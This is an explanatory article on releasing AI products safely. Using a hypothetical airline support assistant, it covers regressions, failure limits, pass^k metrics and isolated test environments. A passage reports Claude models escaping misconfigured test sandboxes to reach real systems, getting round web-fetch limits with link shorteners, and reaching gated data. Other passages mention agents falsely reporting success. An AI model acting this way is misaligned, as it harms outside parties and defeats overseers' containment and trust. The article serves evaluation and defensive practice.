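# Releasing AI products without breaking their critical functions: evaluation standards, release gates and staged rollouts

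## What counts as a release, and how AI products break

Release management for AI products is the work of deciding when a changed version of an AI system may replace the one people already use. Most of its methods come from ordinary software engineering, such as testing before launch, releasing to a few users first, and keeping a way to restore the previous version. These methods are harder to apply to AI products because the products' behaviour comes largely from a trained model whose answers no programmer wrote, so nobody can read an edit and know everything it will do. An update can improve a product on average and still break something its users depend on. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked in the previous version works less well, or not at all, in the new one.

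Suppose an airline's website has a support assistant that answers questions about baggage and fares, looks up bookings, moves passengers to other flights and pays refunds. A critical function is something the product must keep doing correctly because users would otherwise lose money, safety, data or their main reason for using it. Paying the right refund to the right passenger is a critical function, while greeting the passenger by name probably isn't.

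### The parts that can change

Several parts produce the reply the passenger sees. The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the passenger's message. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, such as a booking lookup, carries out the actions it requests and trims long conversations. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Serving hardware and software run the model. Many products also search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input.

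A change to any of these is a release if it reaches users and can alter what the product does. An edit to one sentence of the system prompt is therefore a release, just as a new model is. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that teams rerun their tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes.

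Changes to serving infrastructure also count as releases. In August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine rebalancing of traffic. A second infrastructure fault in the same weeks put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a later run of complaints about its programming assistant to a changed default setting, a harness bug and one line of the system prompt.

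The user writes little of the text that the model receives. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. (A coding agent is a product that reads, edits and runs a programmer's code.) In the latest release of each agent, the user's words made up less than 0.1% of the request. The test prompt was only 21 characters long, and a real programmer would write more, but Claude Code's request was about 74,000 characters long. Tool descriptions made up 77% of that and the system prompt 13%, so a team that reviews only its system prompt overlooks most of its instructions. About 29% of updates changed the text surrounding the user's prompt, usually by a percent or two. Some changes were much larger. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, and the next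 release, a day later, restored them.

Some releases come from outside the company that runs the product. The airline probably rents its model, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a provider's update can change an application's behaviour without notice, leaving users to discover the damage. It recommends pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of the model. But the provider can still change the servers that run a pinned model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. A single repeat can't establish that, because a model can produce different code on two runs even when nothing has changed. The general suspicion is still sound, as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed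 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

A conventional software test supplies an input and checks for one expected output. If the test passed yesterday and fails today, a change has broken something. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing, explains why that inference fails for products built on language models. Following earlier work, it judges groups of related cases instead of single ones.

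One reason is that outputs vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (word fragments), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab traced the variation to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses next. Rewriting the arithmetic routines made all 1,000 answers identical, but increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang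 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

Repeatable outputs would help engineers find bugs, but conventional tests would still be inadequate, because passengers phrase the same request differently and a refund explanation can be correct in many wordings. Sometimes it is also unclear which action is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simulated flight booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the passenger got a better solution, but the model failed the test as written, and a real airline might well agree with that grade.

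Developers therefore test AI products with evaluations, or evals. An eval gives the system an input and scores the result by a fixed rule. The grader, which applies the rule, may be code, another AI model or a person. An assistant can write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists, so Anthropic advises checking the database for the reservation.

One change can also alter behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a small manual trial in which testers moved between versions of Claude. Database and login functions stayed stable, but one version wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra structure, which can break a program that expects the old format.

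Average scores hide such losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term negative flip for a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and measures

negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right).

Suppose the airline's old assistant handles 90 of 100 test conversations correctly and the new one handles 92. If the new version fixes seven conversations but fails five that the old one handled correctly, its negative flip rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, and all five failures could be about refunds. Replacing only the search component also causes negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested three newer search methods on 6,484 questions for which an older method had found a relevant passage. For 0.3% to 0.5% of the questions, the newer method failed to find the passage and a right answer became a wrong one.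 At that rate, an airline answering 10,000 questions a day would give wrong answers to 30 to 50 questions daily that it previously answered correctly.

However, some flips are due to chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different harness can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a model that scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing comparison by running the same harness twice. On 45 hard programming tasks, a median of 13% of results changed when the harness was swapped, and the same share changed when the same harness was rerun. Particular pairings of model and harness still showed real effects. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of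 them by 14 points with another. A developer therefore can't rely on results from a different combination and has to test the one it will ship.

Conventional tests are still useful, mainly for finding code that crashes, but they can miss declines in performance. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each. The solve rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend. Chance accounts for part of that range, since about 12% of task outcomes differed between two runs of the same release, which by itself would spread 35 releases over roughly ten points. Chance is less likely to explain the growth in text processed per task, which rose by 52% between two versions released a day apart while the solve rate stayed at 26%. Every change behind the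 declines they documented had passed the project's automated checks. The five harnesses they surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, which leaves little time for careful inspection by hand.

### Four kinds of break

| Kind of break | In the airline's assistant | A recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The chat window returns only an error | Seven coding-agent releases contained broken packages or program files and sent no request (Paixão and colleagues) |
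| Wrong action | The assistant cancels the wrong booking | Google's Gemini CLI could change files when a user only asked a question (Paixão and colleagues) |
| Loss of quality | Baggage answers become muddled | Thai characters appeared in English answers (Anthropic) |
| Change of manner | The assistant agrees with whatever the passenger claims | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering |

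These kinds of failure differ most in how a developer finds them. A developer can spot an outage quickly from error counts. A product can take a wrong action and still send a fluent, polite message, so somebody has to inspect the actual bookings. Loss of quality may affect only a small, shifting share of requests. When users began complaining in early August 2025, Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late that month.

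A release can change a model's manner while every answer stays factually correct, and users may disagree about whether anything broke. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions on writing comments in code changed five times. In 186 of the 493 releases they captured, the instructions were to add no comments unless asked; from a later release on, they were to match the commenting habits of the surrounding code. A team that relies on comments would report missing comments as a regression, while a team that deletes them would report added ones. Flattery is different because it can harm the users who enjoy it.

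### Two ways to decide wrongly

A developer can err by releasing a bad version or by holding back a good one. The second mistake is less visible, but it also harms passengers, who continue to face faults that the new version would have fixed.

Imagine that the airline's current assistant mishandles 2% of refund conversations. The candidate is either just as good or three times worse, at 6%, and the airline doesn't know which. It runs the candidate on a set of test conversations and releases it if the failures stay within an allowed number. Assuming that failures are independent and the grader makes no mistakes, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

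| Test conversations | Failures allowed | Chance of holding back the good version | Chance of releasing the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.5% | 44% |
| 400 | 14 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

With 100 conversations, a stricter rule passes fewer bad versions but rejects more good ones. Some good versions have unlucky runs and some bad versions have lucky ones, so no cut-off separates them. Quadrupling the number of conversations reduces both kinds of error, but real tests are often too small to keep both low. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points four times in five. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a three-point gain on a single run may be chance.

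Developers make this trade-off, knowingly or not. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) describes each of his thresholds as a compromise between speed and quality. He set the required success rate of a marketing assistant at 80%, although early versions usually scored 92% to 95%. A version that scored ten points lower would still have met that requirement.

More test cases help only with the behaviour they test. Coverage is the share of real uses, states and settings that the tests reach. For example, 400 conversations about single tickets do not test a family booking in which one traveller cancels. Tests also have to be sensitive enough to detect a decline in quality. Anthropic acknowledges that its evals missed the degradation its users were reporting in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

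### From naming functions to undoing a release

Before it has anything to release, the airline names the critical functions and gives each a failure limit, the highest failure rate at which it may release that function. It writes evals for these functions and puts those covering what the assistant already does well into a regression suite, which it runs on every change. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on such a suite, so that a drop points to a fault; scores on evals of new abilities should start low and climb. Before relying on the scores, the airline checks the graders and works out how much of any difference in scores could be due to chance. The results then determine whether the release is allowed, delayed or rejected at the release gate.

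A version that passes the gate still shouldn't reach every passenger at once. The airline's own staff can use it first, which is called dogfooding. In a shadow run, the new version processes real requests while passengers see only the old version's answers. A canary release then sends a small share of real traffic to the new version, so that faults appear while few people are exposed. The airline may also run an A/B test, which gives passengers the old or the new version at random and compares the results.

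If the new version turns out to be bad, the airline rolls it back, returning users to the previous version. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the stray Thai characters, eight days after deploying it. A rollback restores only the software, so a refund that the assistant has already paid into the wrong account stays there until somebody recovers it.

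## Naming the critical functions and setting a failure limit for each

It makes sense to start the list with whatever the assistant can change. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, 10,000 of them refund requests. It can pay out money and cancel bookings, and a few passengers will write to it because they have fallen ill or lost a child at the airport. The airline names three critical functions: refunding the right person, cancelling the right booking and passing emergencies to a human. Tone isn't critical, because a curt answer about baggage annoys the passenger but doesn't affect the bag's journey.

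### Ranking the functions

Each function needs a definition precise enough that two people would count the same failures. Anthropic warns that two engineers can read the same specification and still disagree about unusual cases. They might disagree, for example, about whether refunding the right passenger the wrong amount counts as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checked four rules separately in simulated customer service. The assistant had to avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify identity, and follow policy even when a customer tried to get round it. The airline counts a refund that breaks any of these rules as a wrong refund.

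The count of refund errors also has to include refunds that passengers were owed and didn't get. Otherwise, an assistant could avoid paying the wrong person by refusing every request. Similarly, it could avoid missing an emergency by forwarding every conversation to staff. Each function therefore needs a limit on acting wrongly and another on failing to act.

How strict those limits should be depends on how bad one failure is, how often the function runs, whether the airline can undo the damage, and whether the passenger will notice. The daily counts for cancellations and emergencies are only illustrative.

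| Function | Uses a day | Harm from one failure | Can the airline undo it? | Will the passenger notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding the right person | 10,000 | Lost money | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | The unpaid passenger will, days later; the one paid by mistake may keep quiet |
| Cancelling the right booking | 3,000 | A missed trip | Until the seat is resold or the plane leaves | Perhaps only at the airport |
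| Passing emergencies to a human | 20 | Injury or worse | No | Yes, but too late |
| Keeping a polite tone | 100,000 | Irritation | Mostly, with an apology | At once |

Engineers have ranked failures like this for decades. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites the US Department of Defense's 1980 procedures for "failure mode, effects and criticality analysis". In a common version of the method, engineers score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. Multiplying can rank a minor failure above a serious one. A missed medical emergency might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30 and a rude reply 2 × 9 × 2 = 36. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the other scores to order functions of similar severity.

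*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how many people they could harm, whether the harm is reversible, how independently the system acts, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurs. It presents its ratings as judgements rather than measured risks, which is probably true of most such tables. Its criteria leave out how often failures occur, but they include the system's independence, which the airline can change. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable when nobody does. If staff had to approve every refund above $500, the assistant would make as many mistakes as before, but fewer of the expensive ones would be paid out.

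It is easy to misjudge whether users will notice a failure, because a language model can describe a failure as a success. Complaints will undercount failures of this kind. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls a system "fail-plausible" when it turns an internal error into fluent, false output. In one case, a logging bug stored a web error page where the model expected source material. The model wrote a confident industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No detector flagged the analysis, and the user received it as a routine digest. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on simulated business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. On average, about a tenth of the failures were completed changes that left the records wrong, sometimes while the assistant reported success. The share ranged from 2% for the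 best models to 28% for the worst.

### Three ways to set a limit

The airline can require wrong refunds to stay at or below an absolute rate of 0.1% of refund requests, or ten a day. It can base this limit on how many errors its staff can repair. If they can trace and correct ten wrong refunds a day, an eleventh starts a backlog. An absolute rate is easy to explain, and it stays the same when the product gets worse.

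A failure limit can still be too loose or too strict. If the current version gets only 0.02% of refunds wrong, a limit of 0.1% allows the next release to increase wrong refunds from two a day to ten. Maiorano's 80% requirement for a marketing assistant was loose in the same way. Available models may be unable to meet a strict limit. On the booking tasks that Li and colleagues set, the best model succeeded 68% of the time. Those tasks required nearly nine actions each on average, so the success rate for ordinary refunds should be higher. But an airline that wants 99.9% and can't get it has to narrow what the assistant does, or it will be tempted to relax the limit.

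A second approach is to require that the new version be no worse than the current one. Teams then don't have to agree on a target score, and because both versions are tested on the same cases, an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash used this rule when it replaced the model behind its ordering assistant. Scores dropped sharply at first. Engineers found that the new model formatted some tool inputs differently and interpreted parts of the old prompt differently, and fixed both problems. DoorDash switched once the new model matched the old one "within the noise of the harness", and replies came 35% faster with no measured loss of quality.

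The rule's weakness is that allowance for noise. No finite test can prove two versions equal, so the rule has to allow some apparent loss, and small losses add up. Suppose the airline accepts a rise of up to 0.1 percentage points in its refund failure rate with each release. If the rate starts at 0.1%, nine passing releases can raise it to 1.0%, or 100 wrong refunds a day.

Drug researchers call this slide bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software that developers keep updating. The simulation scored each version on the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved one score and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. The simulated manufacturer made one score 2.5 points worse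 and the other 1.25 points better, then swapped them for the next update. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the approval policy compared updates only with the current version, both scores ended well below where they had started.

Comparing every update with the first version prevents a slide below that version but still lets later updates undo improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. By then almost any version could beat the original, so the policy worked about as badly as approving everything. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far controlled bio-creep. This rule is more cautious, and comparing updates only with the current version gave better average performance in the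 second simulation. For a function like refunds, the caution seems worthwhile. The airline can keep the results of its best past version and test new candidates against those as well.

The airline's first assistant has no previous version to match. The third approach compares it with what passengers would otherwise use, such as a web form or a call centre. This comparison comes closest to showing whether a release helps people.

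The British government used a comparison of this kind for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% before the service decided to widen access. To support that decision, it also reports that Chat scored higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions. According to Public Sector Network, a professional network for government staff, the minister Ian Murray told *The Times* that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". The Government Digital Service's account gives no accuracy figure for human advisers.

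Consumer assistants are a fair comparison for Chat when people would otherwise have used one, but not when they would have phoned. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which Chat can't do. Public Sector Network also points out that an answer can state the general rule correctly but be unsafe to act on because it leaves out the exception that applies. A call-centre worker who misreads the refund policy gives wrong answers only on their own calls, while an assistant that makes the same mistake can repeat it in thousands of conversations in a single morning.

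No single approach is enough, so the airline combines them. It uses the call centre's measured error rate to decide whether to launch an assistant at all. After that, every release must keep wrong refunds at or below 0.1% and do no worse than the best earlier version, within a margin the airline wrote down in advance.

### Why an average hides damage

Suppose a new version satisfies passengers in 92% of the 90,000 daily conversations that aren't about refunds, up from 90%, but its accuracy on the 10,000 refund conversations falls from 99.9% to 99.0%. The overall share of conversations that go well rises from 91.0% to 92.7%, so the release looks like a clear success on a dashboard that shows only that number. But wrong refunds have risen from 10 a day to 100. Even when reported separately, the drop in refund accuracy looks small as a percentage, so it helps to write limits as failures per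 day.

Averages over different kinds of work mislead in the same way. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score in Li and colleagues' tests, 66.5%, but scored only 50% on booking tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 68%. An airline choosing by overall score would have missed the better model for bookings. An overall score also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) notes that a model with 75% accuracy might fail recoverably or catastrophically in the other 25% of cases.

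Weighting failures by severity helps only partly. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. A system that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, because behaving safely 99% of the time can't make up for catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. That protects safety from being traded against speed or consistency, but the formula still lets fewer minor violations pay for more serious ones. The airline needs a separate limit for the serious ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested in customer service.

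Instead of averaging scores, a team can set a separate limit for each function, so that gains on one can't offset a failure on another. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and consistency. Each change had to aim to improve at least one without compromising the others. This is close to the rule Feng and colleagues tested, with the permitted loss set to zero.

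Such rules block more good updates as the list of critical functions grows. If each of six measures has a 5% chance of showing a false decline, and the measures are independent, about 26% of good updates will fail at least one. This delays improvements that users would welcome, which is the practical reason to leave tone off the list. If politeness ever caused real damage, for example by leading the assistant to agree with passengers who weren't owed a refund, the damage would show up in the refund measure.

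Anthropic describes the same choice within a single test. A team can add up weighted scores and require a minimum total, require every check to pass, or mix the two. In its refund example, the test checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, processed the refund and showed empathy. With weighted scores, a high empathy score could offset a failed refund. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an assistant that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but when deciding on a release, the airline should require every payment check to pass and score empathy separately.

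Descript, which makes video-editing software, offers a simple way to sort such checks. According to Anthropic, it built its evals around three parts of a successful edit: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". For the airline, not breaking things means leaving other bookings and accounts alone, doing what the passenger asked means making sure the refund arrives, and doing it well means being clear and polite. The failure limit can be strictest for the first and loosest for the last. A passenger who doesn't get a refund can ask again, but deleting someone else's booking harms a person who had no part in the request.

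### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, a limit also has to specify how many attempts count. Two similar-looking measures give very different answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success *p*, then

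pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Take an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its pass@3 is 98% and its pass^3 is 42%.

Pass@k suits work where failed attempts do little harm and somebody can pick out the good one. For example, a programmer can ask for three versions of a function, run the tests and keep the one that works. But a failed refund attempt may already have paid the wrong person, and trying again doesn't bring the money back. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k for such cases. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. The benchmark runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs. With 15 successes in 20 runs and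 *k* = 3, that is 455/1,140, or about 40%. The benchmark then averages the results over tasks.

The order of those steps matters when some tasks are harder than others. If an assistant always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another, its average success rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, or 56%. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have had a 0.03% chance of succeeding at any given task all 20 times. It did so on 47.5% of the tasks and averaged about 36% on the rest. Because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, a developer can let the assistant handle the requests it gets right and send the others to staff. Qwen3.8-27B was less dependable, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

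Twenty successes in a row don't show that a task is safe at the airline's scale, though, because an assistant that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of passing all 20 runs. Pass^k is also an average over tasks, so it may not change if an update makes ten baggage tasks more reliable and ten refund tasks less reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends comparing repeated runs of each task before and after a change, which would show both effects.

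### Limits that developers have published

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* advises companies to decide in advance which results will block a release, since even well-designed tests may otherwise have no effect. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes Dropbox's unusually specific rules for Dash, a product that searches a company's files and answers questions about them. Dropbox blocks a change if a citation is missing, if the slowest 5% of answers take more than five seconds, or if source F1, a score for finding the right sources, falls below 0.85. It records tone and formatting on dashboards but doesn't block a change because of them.

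Source F1 combines precision (P), the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, with recall (R), the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The formula lets precision and recall partly offset each other. With perfect precision, Dash could miss 26% of the relevant documents and still reach 0.85. Dropbox measures recall separately in its larger test runs, and a team should measure it separately if a missing document could cause serious harm.

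DoorDash says its assistant met a "production launch bar" but doesn't say what the bar was. Xu and colleagues report that an eight-point gain in quality scores before the national launch cut error rates nearly in half. If both figures refer to the same score, the error rate at launch was a little above 8%.

GOV.UK Chat was 90% accurate in testing, but the Government Digital Service doesn't say what figure would have stopped the wider release. It also reports that Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions Chat answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete. Chat links to the official page so that users can check its answers, but a passenger can't check a refund before the assistant sends it. At 90% accuracy, the airline would get 1,000 refund requests wrong every day.

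## Building tests that cover the critical functions

The airline can't enforce its limit on wrong refunds until it has refund requests to try on each new version. Anthropic says teams often put off building tests because they think they need hundreds, and it recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A small set is enough at first because changes to a young product tend to have large effects. As the product matures and its remaining faults become rarer, the airline will need more tests and harder ones.

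### Turning failures into test cases

The quickest source of tasks is what developers already check by hand before a release. The bug tracker and the support queue come next, starting with the failures that hurt users most. Suppose an airline passenger complained that her refund went to a stranger with the same surname. To turn the complaint into a test, the airline saves a copy of both bookings, records who should get the money, and gives a second language model a description of the passenger so it can play her part in the conversation. When the conversation ends, a program checks the payment records.

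A good task is one where two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, showed one way a task can fail this standard. If the task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the test checks only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The airline would make the same mistake if its policy allowed refunds by card or voucher but its test accepted only card refunds.

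Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, meaning a known correct result that passes every check. An experienced call-centre worker could carry out the refund in the test system, and an engineer could then run the checks on the records. If the checks fail, the test is broken. Anthropic also says that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually at fault. A reference solution can't expose a check that accepts everything, so it helps to also save a wrong result, such as the same refund paid to the stranger, and confirm that the check rejects it.

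The suite also needs cases in which the assistant shouldn't act. Anthropic learned this while adding web search to its Claude chatbot. If the team had tested only questions that need a search, such as today's weather, the model could have ended up searching for almost everything. So the team also wrote questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. It revised both the prompts and the evals many times to get the balance right.

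For the airline's emergency function, the matching cases are messages like "I'm dying to get home". If 20 of 100,000 daily conversations were real emergencies and the assistant forwarded 1% of the rest, staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only one alert in 51 would be real, and staff might stop hurrying to respond.

Engineers don't have to write all the tests themselves. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. At the airline, call-centre staff are probably the people who know how passengers try to get refunds they aren't owed.

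### A clean and closed place to run the tests

Each test should start from a fresh copy of the airline's records. If one test pays a refund and marks the booking as refunded, the next test that uses that booking will fail even if the new version works correctly. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts.

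Anthropic's training material for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a script that guards against this. For each test, the script makes a new working copy of the code as it stood before the task and deletes the test files so the agent can't see the checks. It then adds the instructions being tested and, when the agent has finished, grades the result with a copy of the checks that it made before the first run. Anthropic warns against using a setting that makes Claude Code start faster by skipping the project's instruction files, which the suite is supposed to test.

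The test environment must also contain the assistant's actions. An agent can take real actions during a test, and if the barriers fail, it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

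An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. That incident dated from January 2026 and was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An engineer can detect the same mistake in a minute by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before the first run.

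Less dramatic damage is also possible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

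That makes the tests safer but less realistic. A product that searches the web will encounter pages that a closed test can't contain, and saved copies of pages go out of date. Another remedy is to supervise the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic searched recent transcripts for escapes, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find models taking advantage of configuration mistakes.

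The airline is more exposed to accidents than to hacking. A test refund could reach the real payment processor, or a test cancellation could free a real seat. Telling the assistant that it's only a test wouldn't prevent these accidents, so the airline should connect it to imitation payment and booking services and give it passwords that don't work anywhere else.

### How the mix of tests sets the release line

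When a team judges a release by its total score, each function affects the result in proportion to its share of the tests:

change in total score = share of tests × change in the function's success rate.

If refunds make up 2% of the tests and their success rate falls from 100% to 50%, the overall score falls by one point. Many teams would dismiss a one-point fall as noise. If the airline did so, it would accept 5,000 failed refund requests a day, even though nobody had chosen 50% as the failure limit for refunds. If refunds made up 10% of the tests, allowing a one-point fall in the overall score would allow a ten-point fall in refund success. If they made up half the tests, it would allow only a two-point fall. A function with no tests can fail completely without changing the score.

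Separate limits for each function, as the airline has adopted, prevent a good overall score from hiding one function's failures, but a function's own score can still hide failures within it. If family bookings make up 2% of the refund tests, half of the family refund tests can fail and lower the refund score by only one point. The mix of tests therefore still matters, and a team can base it on how often each type of case occurs or how much harm a failure would do.

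When the airline weights tests by traffic, each function gets the same share of tests as it has of real conversations. Weighting by harm multiplies that share by the damage a single failure causes. The table divides 500 tests both ways. Its harm figures are invented, on a scale where one muddled answer about baggage counts as 1.

| Function | Conversations a day | Harm of one failure | Tests, by traffic | Tests, by traffic × harm |
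|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 86,980 | 1 | 435 | 44 |
| Refunds | 10,000 | 20 | 50 | 101 |
| Cancellations | 3,000 | 100 | 15 | 152 |
| Emergencies | 20 | 20,000 | 0 | 203 |

A score weighted by traffic is a useful estimate of how often a typical conversation goes well, and the weights are easy to defend because anyone can count conversations. But the airline would need 5,000 tests to include a single emergency. Weighting by harm gives emergencies the most tests, and the score then estimates total damage. But somebody has to decide how many muddled baggage answers equal one missed medical emergency. If the airline doubled the harm it assigns to an emergency, emergencies would take 288 of the 500 tests instead of 203. Weighting by harm also leaves only 44 tests for the conversations that 87% of passengers have, so a general decline in ordinary answers could go unnoticed.

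The two methods are mostly compatible, because the number of tests a function gets and its weight in a score are separate choices. The airline can run 200 emergency tests to check whether the emergency limit is met, then give emergencies a weight of 0.02% when it estimates how satisfied passengers will be. Harm is a better guide than traffic to how many tests each function needs, but traffic is more useful for choosing the requests within a function. For example, most refund tests can resemble the refund requests people usually make.

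A list organised by function will miss harms that don't belong to any one function. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, which draws on work with a clinical research product, sorts these harms into six categories and recommends a separate set of tests for each. The categories are factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate or accidental misuse. For the airline, out-of-scope advice might mean telling a pregnant passenger that it's safe for her to fly. The framework counts such an answer as a failure even when it is correct, because the product isn't meant to give medical advice.

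Rare states also need tests. Suppose a refund can involve four kinds of ticket, three payment methods, five languages, and a conversation that is either new or resumed after a break, for a total of 120 combinations. Testers often run only enough combinations to cover every pair of values at least once, such as vouchers with Spanish or family tickets with resumed conversations, which takes about 20 tests here. This pairwise testing misses faults that need three conditions at once, but it covers every individual condition, and overlooking just one can be enough to break a product.

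### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes that had reached users despite its tests. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evals.

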